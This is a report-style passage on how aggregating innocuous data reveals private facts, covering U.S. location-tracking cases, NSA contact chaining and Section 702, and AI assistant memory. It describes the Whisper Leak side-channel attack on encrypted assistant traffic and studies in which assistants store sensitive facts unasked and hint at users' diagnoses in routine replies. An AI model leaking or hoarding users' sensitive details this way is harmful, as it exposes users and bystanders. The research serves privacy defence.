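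*United States v. Maynard* (2010) applied that reasoning to police surveillance. Investigators had used GPS to track a Jeep driven by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner suspected of dealing cocaine, for 28 days without a valid warrant. The appeals court in Washington held that this was a search. It reasoned that no stranger would observe all of a person's movements for a month, so Jones had not exposed his to the public. The court also found that the whole month revealed more than the separate trips. For example, a visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman by itself, but a good deal more if she goes to a baby shop a few weeks later. The judges cited *Sims*, in which the same argument had helped the CIA to keep information secret.

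The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but the majority's reason was that officers had physically attached the tracker to the Jeep. The aggregation argument appeared in two concurring opinions. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, thought short-term tracking was acceptable and long-term tracking usually was not, and that four weeks was clearly too long. Justice Sotomayor was troubled by short-term tracking too, and asked whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements in a way that reveals their politics, religion and sexual habits.

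Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that judges could not turn the mosaic theory into a workable rule. Courts had traditionally asked whether each step of an investigation was a search. Under the mosaic theory, every step may be lawful until a later one turns the whole series into a search. An officer would need to know how many days of surveillance are too many and whether a two-week gap resets the count. Courts would need to decide whether GPS data and camera footage belong to the same mosaic, and which evidence to exclude once a mosaic exists. Kerr wanted courts to reject the theory and leave new limits to legislatures. The officer's problem is close to that of the 500 silos, except that the officer has to solve it during an investigation.

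The Supreme Court did little to answer him in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The police had obtained 127 days of records showing which masts a robbery suspect's mobile phone had used. The Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements, and that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It declined to say whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

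### Chatrie v. United States

A man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, on 20 May 2019. Witnesses and camera footage suggested he had been talking on a mobile phone, but the police had little other evidence. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which starts from a place and a time rather than from a suspect. The warrant required Google to conduct a three-step search of records from Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes (*Chatrie v. United States*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

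1. Google would supply location data, without names, for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after it.
2. The police would narrow the list, and Google would supply two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside the 150-metre circle.
3. The police would narrow the list again, and Google would supply names and phone numbers for the rest.

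Google then named three people. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area immediately afterwards. In the terms this report uses for conversations, the first two steps extracted and filtered facts, and the third linked the remaining records to people.

The trial judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. A panel of appeals judges decided there had been no search, since Chatrie had voluntarily exposed only two hours of data to Google. The full appeals court then split 7–7 on that question, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court geofence ruling expands constitutional privacy protection for electronic records*.

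On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the police had conducted a search, because everything that had mattered in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly. Phone-mast records place a phone within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, about 101 times a day. Location History placed it within about 20 metres, 720 times a day, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Many people also used the service as a personal journal, which made the records more like their own property than phone-mast data, which they never see.

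The government argued that obtaining only a short stretch of data did not count as a search. This argument uses the mosaic theory against the defendant, because if a search begins only when the police have enough pieces, they may freely take a few. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to set a minimum. It reasoned that even brief monitoring can expose someone's family, political or religious ties, and that where the Fourth Amendment applies, the quantity of information doesn't matter. The justices thought this especially sensible when the police can choose which part of an all-encompassing database to take.

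The government's other argument was the third-party doctrine. In the 1970s the Court had held that people lose their expectation of privacy in bank records and dialled phone numbers because they have given that information to a company. The majority declined to extend this to Location History because it is more revealing and users do not share it in the ordinary sense of wanting someone else to see or use it. Google had repeatedly prompted people to switch it on, often warning that their devices would not work correctly otherwise. Justice Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do" (quoted in The Daily Signal's *‘Irresponsible Escapade’*).

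Six justices supported the result, but Kagan wrote for only five, including herself. Justice Gorsuch rejects the *Katz* test and would instead ask whether the location history counted as one of Chatrie's "papers or effects", the amendment's own words, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Justice Alito wrote the main dissent, which Justices Thomas and Barrett joined in part, and Barrett also wrote her own, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* reports. Alito accused the majority of "striking a pose". The dissent also criticized the majority for relying mainly on *Carpenter* rather than older precedent, and the majority replied "guilty as charged", according to Versus Texas' *Chatrie v United States*. Alito had also dissented in *Carpenter*, and in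 *Jones* he had distinguished long tracking from short.

The Court left the appeals court to decide whether each of the warrant's three steps had probable cause and was particular enough, meaning specific about what the police could search. Justice Jackson, in a separate opinion that Justice Sotomayor joined, wrote that the second and third steps failed the particularity requirement. Even if the appeals court finds the warrant invalid, Chatrie may still lose the case if the courts continue to accept that the police acted in good faith.

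### Whether a mosaic is still necessary

For mobile phone location records, *Chatrie* seems to make the mosaic theory unnecessary. If obtaining two hours of data is enough to count as a search, nobody needs to prove that the records together reveal a detailed picture of a person's life, and Kerr's question about when the mosaic begins no longer arises. Kerr (2026) supported the government in the case, in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*.

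Yet the reasons for the rule are largely about aggregation. The Court protects two hours of location data because they come from a database that can reconstruct almost anyone's movements, and because a few movements can lead to conclusions about the rest of a person's life. In *Maynard*, the mosaic theory was a test to apply to each investigation, but it has become a reason to protect a whole category of records. Police can follow a category rule more easily, although courts must now decide which categories qualify.

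The older version of the theory probably still matters where no single piece of information is protected. Suppose officers combine fifty sightings of a car on public roads with a suspect's public posts. *Chatrie* does not make any of those items private, so a defendant would have to argue, as Jones did, that the collection is different from its parts. Kerr's objections to that argument would apply in full.

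### What applies to conversations with an AI system

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and those who act for it. A provider that reads its own logs, links accounts and infers that two companies plan to merge is not conducting a search under the amendment and needs no warrant, though privacy law and the provider's own promises may limit what it does. The amendment also does not restrain a business rival or an intruder.

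Search law matters when the police demand chat logs. The U.S. Supreme Court compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. A conversation about an illness or a debt seems closer to those than to a list of dialled numbers, and on Justice Gorsuch's approach it seems to resemble a person's papers. But the case concerned location data, and Don't Let It Go (2026), a legal commentator's blog, says it is far from clear what the decision means for other records held by service providers.

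The government could point out that someone who asks an assistant to rewrite a letter wants the provider's system to use the letter, whereas a phone user has no particular wish for Google to use a record of their movements. Whether that counts as sharing may depend on whether courts see the system as a tool, like a word processor, or as a third party that receives the message. The tool comparison seems better where no employee normally reads the text, but it is less convincing if the provider also studies conversations for its own purposes.

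Bystanders are in a worse position because Fourth Amendment rights are personal. Nadia probably could not challenge a search of her sister's account, even if the police learned only about Nadia's treatment from it.

Secrecy law applies less directly to private companies. They cannot classify information, and the executive order covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. The nearest private equivalent is trade-secret law. Quist notes that under this law a unique combination of features can be a protectable secret even if each feature is public. That could help a manufacturer with an unusual process, but not a person whose scattered remarks reveal an illness.

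Section 1.7(e) is still a useful test for a provider that wants to publish a report on its users' conversations or let an assistant reuse them. The provider can ask whether combining the conversations reveals a relationship that no single conversation does, and whether revealing it would harm someone. Quist's puzzle is also much less of an obstacle here. An adversary could compile public report titles without the government's help, but outsiders ordinarily can't compile a company's private user conversations, so protecting the pooled record does keep information from them.

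Quist's preferred remedy, finding the key piece and protecting it in advance, is harder to apply to an AI system. Officials who classify documents can review them before release. Nobody reviews the questions that employees of Marlow and Tarn send to an AI assistant, and the chief executive's assistant has no reason to think that a hotel booking is sensitive, because it becomes sensitive only when combined with the other three questions.

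## What signals intelligence does with pooled communications

Intelligence agencies have long combined mundane items of information, such as hotel bookings. Signals intelligence is the collection and study of other people's communications, and agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) practise it on pools of calls and messages that are almost all innocent. Their methods are a guide to what a capable reader could do with the pooled record of an AI assistant's conversations.

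### From interception to report

An agency first collects communications by intercepting traffic on a cable or radio link, or by ordering a company to hand over messages or records. This yields far more than anyone could read, so software then selects the items that match a target's phone number, email address or other identifier.

Traffic analysis is the study of metadata, which is data about messages rather than their content, such as who contacts whom, when, how often and for how long. An enemy can identify a military headquarters by the many units it exchanges messages with, even without deciphering any of the messages. Similarly, a run of late calls between Marlow, Tarn and the same law firm would point to their merger.

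Encryption does not prevent traffic analysis. In 2025 Microsoft researchers demonstrated this for AI assistants with an attack they named Whisper Leak. An assistant usually sends its reply in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces, and these patterns can reveal whether a chat is about a topic the eavesdropper chose in advance. The eavesdropper must be able to observe the connection, as an internet provider or a state may be, but doesn't need access to the assistant's logs. The attack doesn't recover the text, and the AI provider can make the attack less effective by padding replies with random data.

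Contact chaining uses metadata to find new people, starting from a known number and following its contacts outwards. Enrichment then adds information from other sources, including data that agencies buy. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* cites a press report that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2026), a senator said the FBI director had confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' location data. Software then combines this data into a "pattern of life", meaning a person's routines, regular journeys and associates.

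Selection shrinks the pool, but chaining and enrichment expand it again. During analysis, someone decides what the result means. In the last step, dissemination, the agency sends a report to whoever can act on it.

### A million people in three hops

Suppose each person in a chain has 100 contacts who are not yet in it. The first hop from a suspect's number reaches 100 people, the second reaches 100 × 100 = 10,000, and the third reaches 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000. The total is 1,010,100 people, and 99% of them are in the last hop, which consists of contacts of contacts of the suspect's contacts.

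Real contacts overlap, because people's friends tend to know each other. If half of each person's contacts after the first hop are already on the list, the third hop reaches 250,000 people instead of a million. Phone numbers that many people call have the opposite effect and increase the reach. If one of the suspect's contacts has called a popular pizzeria, everyone who has called it is within three hops.

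The best-documented use of chaining is the NSA's telephone-records programme, which began soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The agency collected the numbers, date, time and duration of most Americans' calls, but not what anyone said. From 2006 it did so under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, with orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance requests in secret. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The fullest public account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material.

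An analyst could search the records only from a "seed", usually a phone number. One of 22 designated officials first had to find reasonable suspicion, based on stated facts, that the seed was associated with terrorism. The search could then extend up to three hops from the seed. The board assumed 75 new contacts per number, so one seed would give the analyst the complete calling records of 5,625 numbers at the second hop and lead to more than 420,000 numbers at the third.

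The NSA searched from fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. On the same assumption, the board calculated that the results would contain records involving more than 120 million numbers. This illustrative figure is probably too high because it assumes that no two seeds shared contacts. The agency also removed some high-volume numbers, which would have excluded the pizzeria's. Even so, most of the people in the results were under no suspicion, although the rule required suspicion for each search.

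### What the telephone records were worth

After Snowden's disclosures, the intelligence agencies listed 12 counterterrorism cases in which the telephone records programme had contributed to a success. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined all 12 and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. It concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value".

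In seven cases, the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, nearly always duplicating what the FBI had learned independently. In five, they helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In four urgent investigations, the NSA passed on numbers quickly, but this did not help disrupt an attack. Some cases belong to more than one of these groups. The records arguably led to an unknown suspect in only one case. In 2007, chaining indirectly connected a number in Somalia to Basaaly Moalin's in San Diego. Moalin had sent money to a terrorist organisation but was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

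Officials replied that intelligence is cumulative, so it is rarely possible to credit one tool with stopping a plot. The board accepted this, but held that a programme affecting nearly every American had to offer something that less intrusive methods could not. Its finding is persuasive partly because the agencies chose the 12 cases themselves and had a strong incentive to choose their best. But the finding is a stronger argument against collecting everyone's records than against chaining, since investigators could usually have obtained a suspect's records with a targeted request.

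The 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway illustrates the difference between metadata and content. The NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to ask for the right mix of ingredients for explosives. The email led the FBI to Najibullah Zazi within days. The telephone records later supplied a number for one of Zazi's associates, whom the FBI already knew about. An assistant's log is mostly content, so the poor results of the telephone programme are weak evidence that such a log would be useless.

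The board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and Congress first reformed it and later ended it.

### The safeguards and their record

American rules on intercepted data rely heavily on minimisation, which means limiting how much an agency keeps, uses and shares about Americans. Query rules govern who may search the data and why, retention limits set a date for deletion, and audits check whether staff followed the rules.

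The telephone programme had all of these, but they protected the original database much better than the records analysts took from it. The NSA had to delete calling records after five years unless they had appeared in search results. From late 2012, the court also allowed software to run the searches automatically and put all records within three hops of any approved seed into a "corporate store". Analysts could search this store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without needing to suspect the person they were looking up, and combine it with other data. The court's orders did not require an audit trail for those searches.

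Before the NSA could send information about an American to another agency, a senior official had to find that the information was related to counterterrorism intelligence and was needed to understand that intelligence. Although its searches were broad, the agency sent out only 277 reports, containing about 2,900 telephone numbers, in the three years to May 2009.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, is a more recent test, and a larger one because it covers the content of messages. It lets agencies order American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The same court approves the targeting, minimisation and query procedures for up to a year at a time, but not the individual targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. *The restoration of FISA Section 702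 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agency gets that message too, and the FBI can later search for the American by name without a warrant.

The FBI's count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. At first sight, the safeguards Congress passed in 2024 worked: agents had to record a reason for each search and obtain approval, and the Justice Department had to audit the searches.

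The 2024 count of 5,518 was incomplete, and it is unclear how many searches it missed. According to a March 2025 court opinion cited by the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits, Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 that the FBI was using a "filtering" tool to search Section 702 data. The bureau was not counting or tracking the searches for Americans that agents made with it.

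Another opinion, from 17 March 2026, is still secret. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The American Prospect (2026) cites a New York Times report that the judge objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process the raw messages. The audits did uncover the first problem, but only after the searches had taken place.

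Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it. Collection continues because the court approved another year of it in March, and the Brennan Center calculates that this approval lasts until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Michigan Public (2026) reports that officials credit Section 702 with contributing to over 60% of the president's daily briefing.

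Supporters, including Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to restore the law before the new Congress meets (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Twenty-seven groups oppose adding the renewal to the annual defence bill, and several want to require warrants for searches about Americans (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include the renewal.

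A warrant requirement would not protect people outside the United States. Section 702 applies to communications and cloud companies, so it could probably also cover a foreigner's conversations with an American AI assistant.

### An assistant's log compared with an intercept

A telephone record shows that two numbers were connected for six minutes, but the analyst has to guess why. Users of an assistant explain why they are asking because they get a better answer that way. If an explanation is unclear, the assistant asks for the missing fact and the user supplies it, whereas an eavesdropper on a phone line has to wait for somebody to mention it.

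Identification is also easier for an AI provider. An intelligence agency may have a phone number without knowing who uses it, whereas many users of an assistant have signed in with an email address and some have paid by card. The provider can put a year of one user's conversations in order without the guesswork that linking records usually involves.

Chaining, however, works badly on an assistant's log. A phone call connects two people, each with a unique number, but a conversation with an assistant normally has only one person in it. Any other people it mentions are bystanders like Nadia, whom users may refer to as "my sister" or by a first name that thousands of people share. Someone could still build chains from shared employers, uploaded documents and full names, but would make far more mistakes at every hop.

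The log also has large gaps, because people use several assistants, or none, and tell them about only some parts of their lives. These gaps rule out one of the few uses the board found for the telephone records, showing that a suspect had no contacts in the country, because that inference needs nearly complete coverage. Investigators can infer almost nothing from the fact that someone has never asked an assistant about explosives.

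Much of what people type to an AI system is not true of them. Novelists plan fictional murders, students ask about nerve agents for an exam, and users invent a sick aunt to get a fuller answer. People lie on the phone too, but few of them spend an evening role-playing. An analyst who took every statement literally would compile detailed but false profiles.

### Reading without analysts

The NSA said that no person ever saw the vast majority of the telephone records. This was partly because of the rules, but the shortage of analysts also protected people, without anyone having to enforce it. According to Just Security, a US Army programme during the Vietnam War used some 1,500 agents to monitor protest and civil rights groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 per agent.

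Language models remove most of this limit. If an analyst needs two minutes to read a conversation, a million conversations take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work. A hundred machines, each running at the speed Mollaeefar and colleagues reported for one, would process them in about 32 hours.

Language models also change the kind of search that is possible. Earlier software mostly matched identifiers, such as a phone number that appeared in two databases, and someone had to sort the data into categories first. The NSA said that every search of its telephone records began with a specific number or other term, and that it did not look for patterns. A language model can read unsorted text and answer an open question that doesn't start from a suspect. In Just Security, a Brennan Center writer gives the example of asking who in a dataset is likely to take part in a protest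 against immigration enforcement.

A search for everyone who sounds likely to organise a rally may escape the existing query rules. The FBI's published figures and the proposed warrant requirement cover searches that use an American's name or other identifying term. This search contains no such term, although it may return a list of Americans.

Rare things are hard to find even when reading messages takes little effort. Suppose that 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning an attack, and that a model detects 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others. It will flag 900 planners and about 1.2 million innocent people, so fewer than one in 1,300 of the people flagged is planning an attack. An agency would then have to check the list by hand or trust it. If it has few analysts and many flags, it has a strong incentive to trust the list, since missing a real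 attacker looks worse than troubling an innocent person.

Models are probably more useful for questions where a few mistakes are tolerable, such as what worries the staff of a foreign ministry or which of 5,000 known employees of a weapons firm have money problems.

### Rules written for databases

Most of the safeguards above depend on an agency having "collected" a record that it can find, restrict and delete. In *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, argues that these ideas stop making sense once an agency trains a model on the records. Feldman was writing about November 2024 guidance on how intelligence agencies may acquire and use AI models.

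Under that guidance, an agency that buys a commercial model is not considered to have collected the model's training data, provided it cannot access the data in its original form. But an agency that trains the model further on information covered by its own privacy rules must follow those rules for use, querying, retention and dissemination. Feldman tests this against the Defense Department's rules.

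- Retention: the department may keep unevaluated information about Americans for at most five years. If one training document reaches its deletion date, the agency may have to discard the whole model.
- Dissemination: staff may see such information only if they need it and have the right training. Everyone who used the model might therefore need access rights to all the documents behind it, even if it never repeated any of them.
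- Querying: a search must be narrow and have a written justification. The guidance suggests that every prompt to the model may count as a search of its training data, although the model generates text and does not look up a record.

Feldman expects cautious agencies to respond by giving up on training their own models and buying commercial ones they cannot inspect. They may also connect an unmodified model to a searchable database, which fits the old rules better but may work less well. Feldman proposes an exemption for models that demonstrably do not memorise their data, have passed adversarial tests and filter personal details out of their answers. The rules would then apply to what the model's users see.

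Feldman argues persuasively that nobody can delete one document from a set of weights. It is less clear that the rules should therefore be looser, because someone who cares most about the people in the documents could take the same fact as a reason not to train on them. Feldman concedes that no safeguard against memorisation is perfect but thinks several together make the risk manageable.

Aggregation also creates a problem for rules about outputs, because a filter for personal details would miss anything like the two remarks about Ben's vote. An agency would need to limit both what its staff may ask a model to work out and what the model may repeat.

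### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over the limits on such questions. The military had put Claude on its classified systems in a pilot programme, under a contract that prohibited using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to replace these restrictions with permission for "any lawful use". According to Just Security, Anthropic refused, the department moved to blacklist it from defence contracts, and the company sued.

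The department's chief technology officer argued that no extra restriction was needed because the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. The principle behind this is reasonable, since in a democracy legislators and courts normally decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier that can veto lawful uses has a power nobody elected it to hold. In an emergency, a commander may also not want to depend on a company's reading of a contract.

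In the contract negotiation, Anthropic replied with the mosaic argument used earlier in court. Its chief executive pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. With AI, the government could turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a massive scale.

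Both sides say they oppose mass domestic surveillance. Their disagreement is largely about whether the term includes analysing data the government has bought. Agencies maintain that the warrant rule in *Carpenter* applies only when they compel a company to hand over records, and *Chatrie* also concerned compelled records. If the agencies are right, a ban on unlawful surveillance does not cover such purchases.

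In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but what the ban covers depends on the same definition. Policy is also easier to change than law. On 5 June the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and replaced it with one that requires respect for Americans' privacy without specifying how.

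A contract can fill some of the gap, as Anthropic's tried to, but a company may have few ways to check how the military uses a model on a classified network. A contract also binds only the customer who signs it, so an agency that dislikes the terms can use another supplier or run a freely available model on its own machines.

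## Memory for one person and memory for a group

An intelligence agency has to collect, link and interpret messages before it can profile anyone. An AI assistant with account memory builds a profile of each user as part of the service, and most of the linking is already done. Shared memory, which draws on several people's sessions, causes different problems.

### From a remark to a stored note

An assistant can use a fact from an earlier session only if software stores the fact and copies it into a new context. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in enough detail to follow a remark through each step.

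1. A language model decides what the user's message calls for: storing, changing, deleting or looking up a memory, or none of these. Someone who mentions having just moved to San Francisco and asks where to have dinner needs both a new note and a search of the old ones.
2. The model rewrites the new fact as a short note with a few keywords, and labels it private or public.
3. The model compares the note with those already in the store, then adds it, updates an older note, or discards it as a duplicate.
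4. A second model converts the note into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

When the user later asks a question, the software converts it into a list of numbers in the same way and looks for notes whose lists point in nearly the same direction. It measures this by cosine similarity, (q · m) / (|q| |m|), where q and m are the lists for the question and the note. The result is 1 if the directions are identical and lower for texts that have less in common.

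A language model then scores the best matches for relevance from 0 to 1. The software averages this with a recency score, which is 0 for the oldest match and 1 for the newest. If the oldest note has a relevance of 0.9 and the newest has 0.4, the oldest would score 0.45 and the newest 0.7. The notes with the highest scores go into the context as ordinary text, where they can affect the reply as much as anything the user has just typed.

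### ChatGPT, Claude and Muse

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of "saved memories" that the model wrote during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that in April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through many past chats and selects what to keep without waiting for a request. In June 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the feature around a more capable version of this process. It had also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which made it practical to include them.

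Dreaming also revises old notes, so a trip planned for July becomes a past trip once July is over. In OpenAI's internal tests, accuracy over time rose from 52.2% with the 2025 system to 75.1%, and factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. Stale facts make a profile less reliable, so updating them makes the memory more useful to the user and to anyone else who obtains it.

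OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources besides chats, so memory can draw on what other people wrote to the user. Users can read and correct a summary, but it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes the subject less likely to come up but does not delete the source. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete the chats and files that contain it, and disconnect any app where it appears. OpenAI leaves the new memory off by default in its workspaces for healthcare organisations and warns against entering patients' health information when using this feature.

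Claude's memory is a list of topics that the model adds to during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their old conversations. By default, the memory excludes health, religion, politics and similar subjects. Users can choose to include these, but Claude never stores certain information, such as government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Under the previous version, deleting a conversation also deleted the notes that came from it, but it no longer does.

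On company plans, Claude's memory is off until the organisation's owner turns it on. Owners cannot view or edit an employee's individual memories, but the organisation's data exports include them, so an employer can apparently read them there.

Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can act on a detail the user mentioned only once. In an example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse plans a dinner party and accounts for the friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. An earlier version of Meta's assistant combined details from private chats with information from people's profiles on Meta's platforms, according to TechRadar's *Meta AI is now the friend that remembers everything about you*.

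All three products routinely store facts about bystanders. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* advertises as one benefit that Claude already knows who the user's manager is and how she likes her updates.

### What ChatGPT had stored

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users who had used this right to get their data and then donated it. About 62% of the users lived in Europe and 34% in the United States.

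The histories record each time ChatGPT updated its saved memories. The researchers found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 people, and searched the message before each one for words such as "remember" or "store". Only 84 of the messages (4%) contained such a request, and ChatGPT created the other 96% of the entries without one.

A keyword search can miss requests that use different words, so the true share may be slightly lower than 96%. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, allowed for misspellings and for requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They still found that over 95% of memory entries for users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were created automatically.

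Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the contents of the memories, and it found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them and especially protected data, most often about health, in 7%. But 91% of participants had at least one memory with personal data, and 54% had at least one with especially protected data. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked it to.

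The 28% figure is a rough estimate, because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on these categories. The legal definition of personal data covers any information about an identifiable person, so arguably almost everything in a named account's memory qualifies.

GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the memories, and it agreed with the annotators on this 93% of the time. One entry recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. But 73% of the psychological memories contained "desires", by far the most common type, which includes ordinary preferences and goals. Much of the material is therefore probably less intimate than the term "psychological information" implies.

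Most of the memories were accurate. GPT-4o judged that 77% restated or paraphrased something in the user's history, 14% followed logically from it, and 9% had weak support or none. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o did not see. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, the system saved a memory that they liked Nirvana. This kind of leap matters more in medicine, where Zaman and Hoque found that memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits.

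Both studies examined memories from before the June 2026 redesign. Dreaming needs no request, so the share of memories created automatically has probably not fallen since then.

Neither figure shows how much one person's memories reveal together. Garimella tried to estimate this in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, an informal analysis of 12,112 memories from 766 users. GPT-5 labelled the memories for less than $10. About 65% of them contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. But when GPT-5 considered each person's memories together, it rated 83% of the 577 users with at least three memories at medium risk of re-identification, and 2.3% at high risk.

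Garimella gives the example of a user from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at SAP and whose wife Maria is expecting their second child. Each fact is unremarkable, but someone who had all of them could probably identify the user with a couple of LinkedIn searches. The risk ratings are a model's estimates, and nobody tested them by trying to find the users. An intruder with a stolen password would still probably do better to start with the memory than with years of chats, because the memory is short and the personal details have already been extracted.

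### What a reply gives away

Information in account memory can also reach people who have no access to the account. An assistant that books hotels or answers emails uses what it has stored about the user, and the recipient may be able to infer some of it from the message.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten invented people, each with 27 harmless memories and three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or money trouble. Five models answered routine messages about travel, meals and meetings on each person's behalf. Another model then tried to guess the attribute from the reply alone.

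An assistant can leak a person's diagnosis without mentioning it. For example, when booking a hotel for someone with diabetes, it might ask for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. A colleague who arranges the travel could easily guess that the person has diabetes.

Huang and colleagues excluded cases where the task required the sensitive information. They also ran every test without the three sensitive records and subtracted the rate of correct guesses in those runs to correct for lucky guesses. Each model wrote five replies per case, and the case counted as a leak if any of them was revealing. The "guessed" columns below count only the guesser's first choice.

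| Model | Named outright | Guessed | Named outright, with privacy instruction | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy instruction told the model to include only the personal details that the recipient needed. With this instruction, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but the hints decreased much less. More reasoning made little difference for GPT-6.1 Sol. With the privacy instruction, the guesser was right in 24.8% of cases at low reasoning effort and 23.9% at high.

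Removing the name of the condition from the memories made almost no difference. For GPT-6.1 Sol with the privacy instruction, the rate was 21.0% with the original records and 20.6% with the edited ones, in which, for example, a tax record still listed insulin but no longer mentioned diabetes. This gives reason to doubt that excluding sensitive topics from memory is enough to protect people. Claude's default might well exclude the insulin too, but Huang and colleagues supplied the memories and did not test any product's filter.

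The percentages are probably higher than the risk from a single ordinary email, because of the five attempts and the guesser's instructions to look for private attributes. But the guesser saw only one reply at a time, while a colleague who books someone's travel all year sees many and can combine them.

Assistants can avoid this and still be helpful. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medication, and get the user's approval before sending a reply that might still reveal something.

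### One memory, several users

A shared memory can carry one person's information into another person's answer without anyone sending a message. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the process with three functions, shown here in slightly simplified notation.

- Write: S′ = W(S, u, x, y, a). After user u makes request x, and the assistant gives reply y and takes actions a, the software updates the shared store from S to S′.
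- Read: z = R(S′, v, q). When a later user v makes request q, the software selects the relevant part of the store, z.
- Answer: (y′, a′) = f(v, q, z). The assistant produces a reply and any actions from the new request and the selected material.

Suppose a hospital's staff share an assistant. User A asks how many patients there were last year, and the assistant correctly counts the last calendar year and answers zero. User B asks the same question but specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months, so the right answer is two. The assistant stores B's definition. User C then asks the question exactly as A did and gets the wrong answer, two. B did nothing improper, and C cannot know that the assistant used B's definition.

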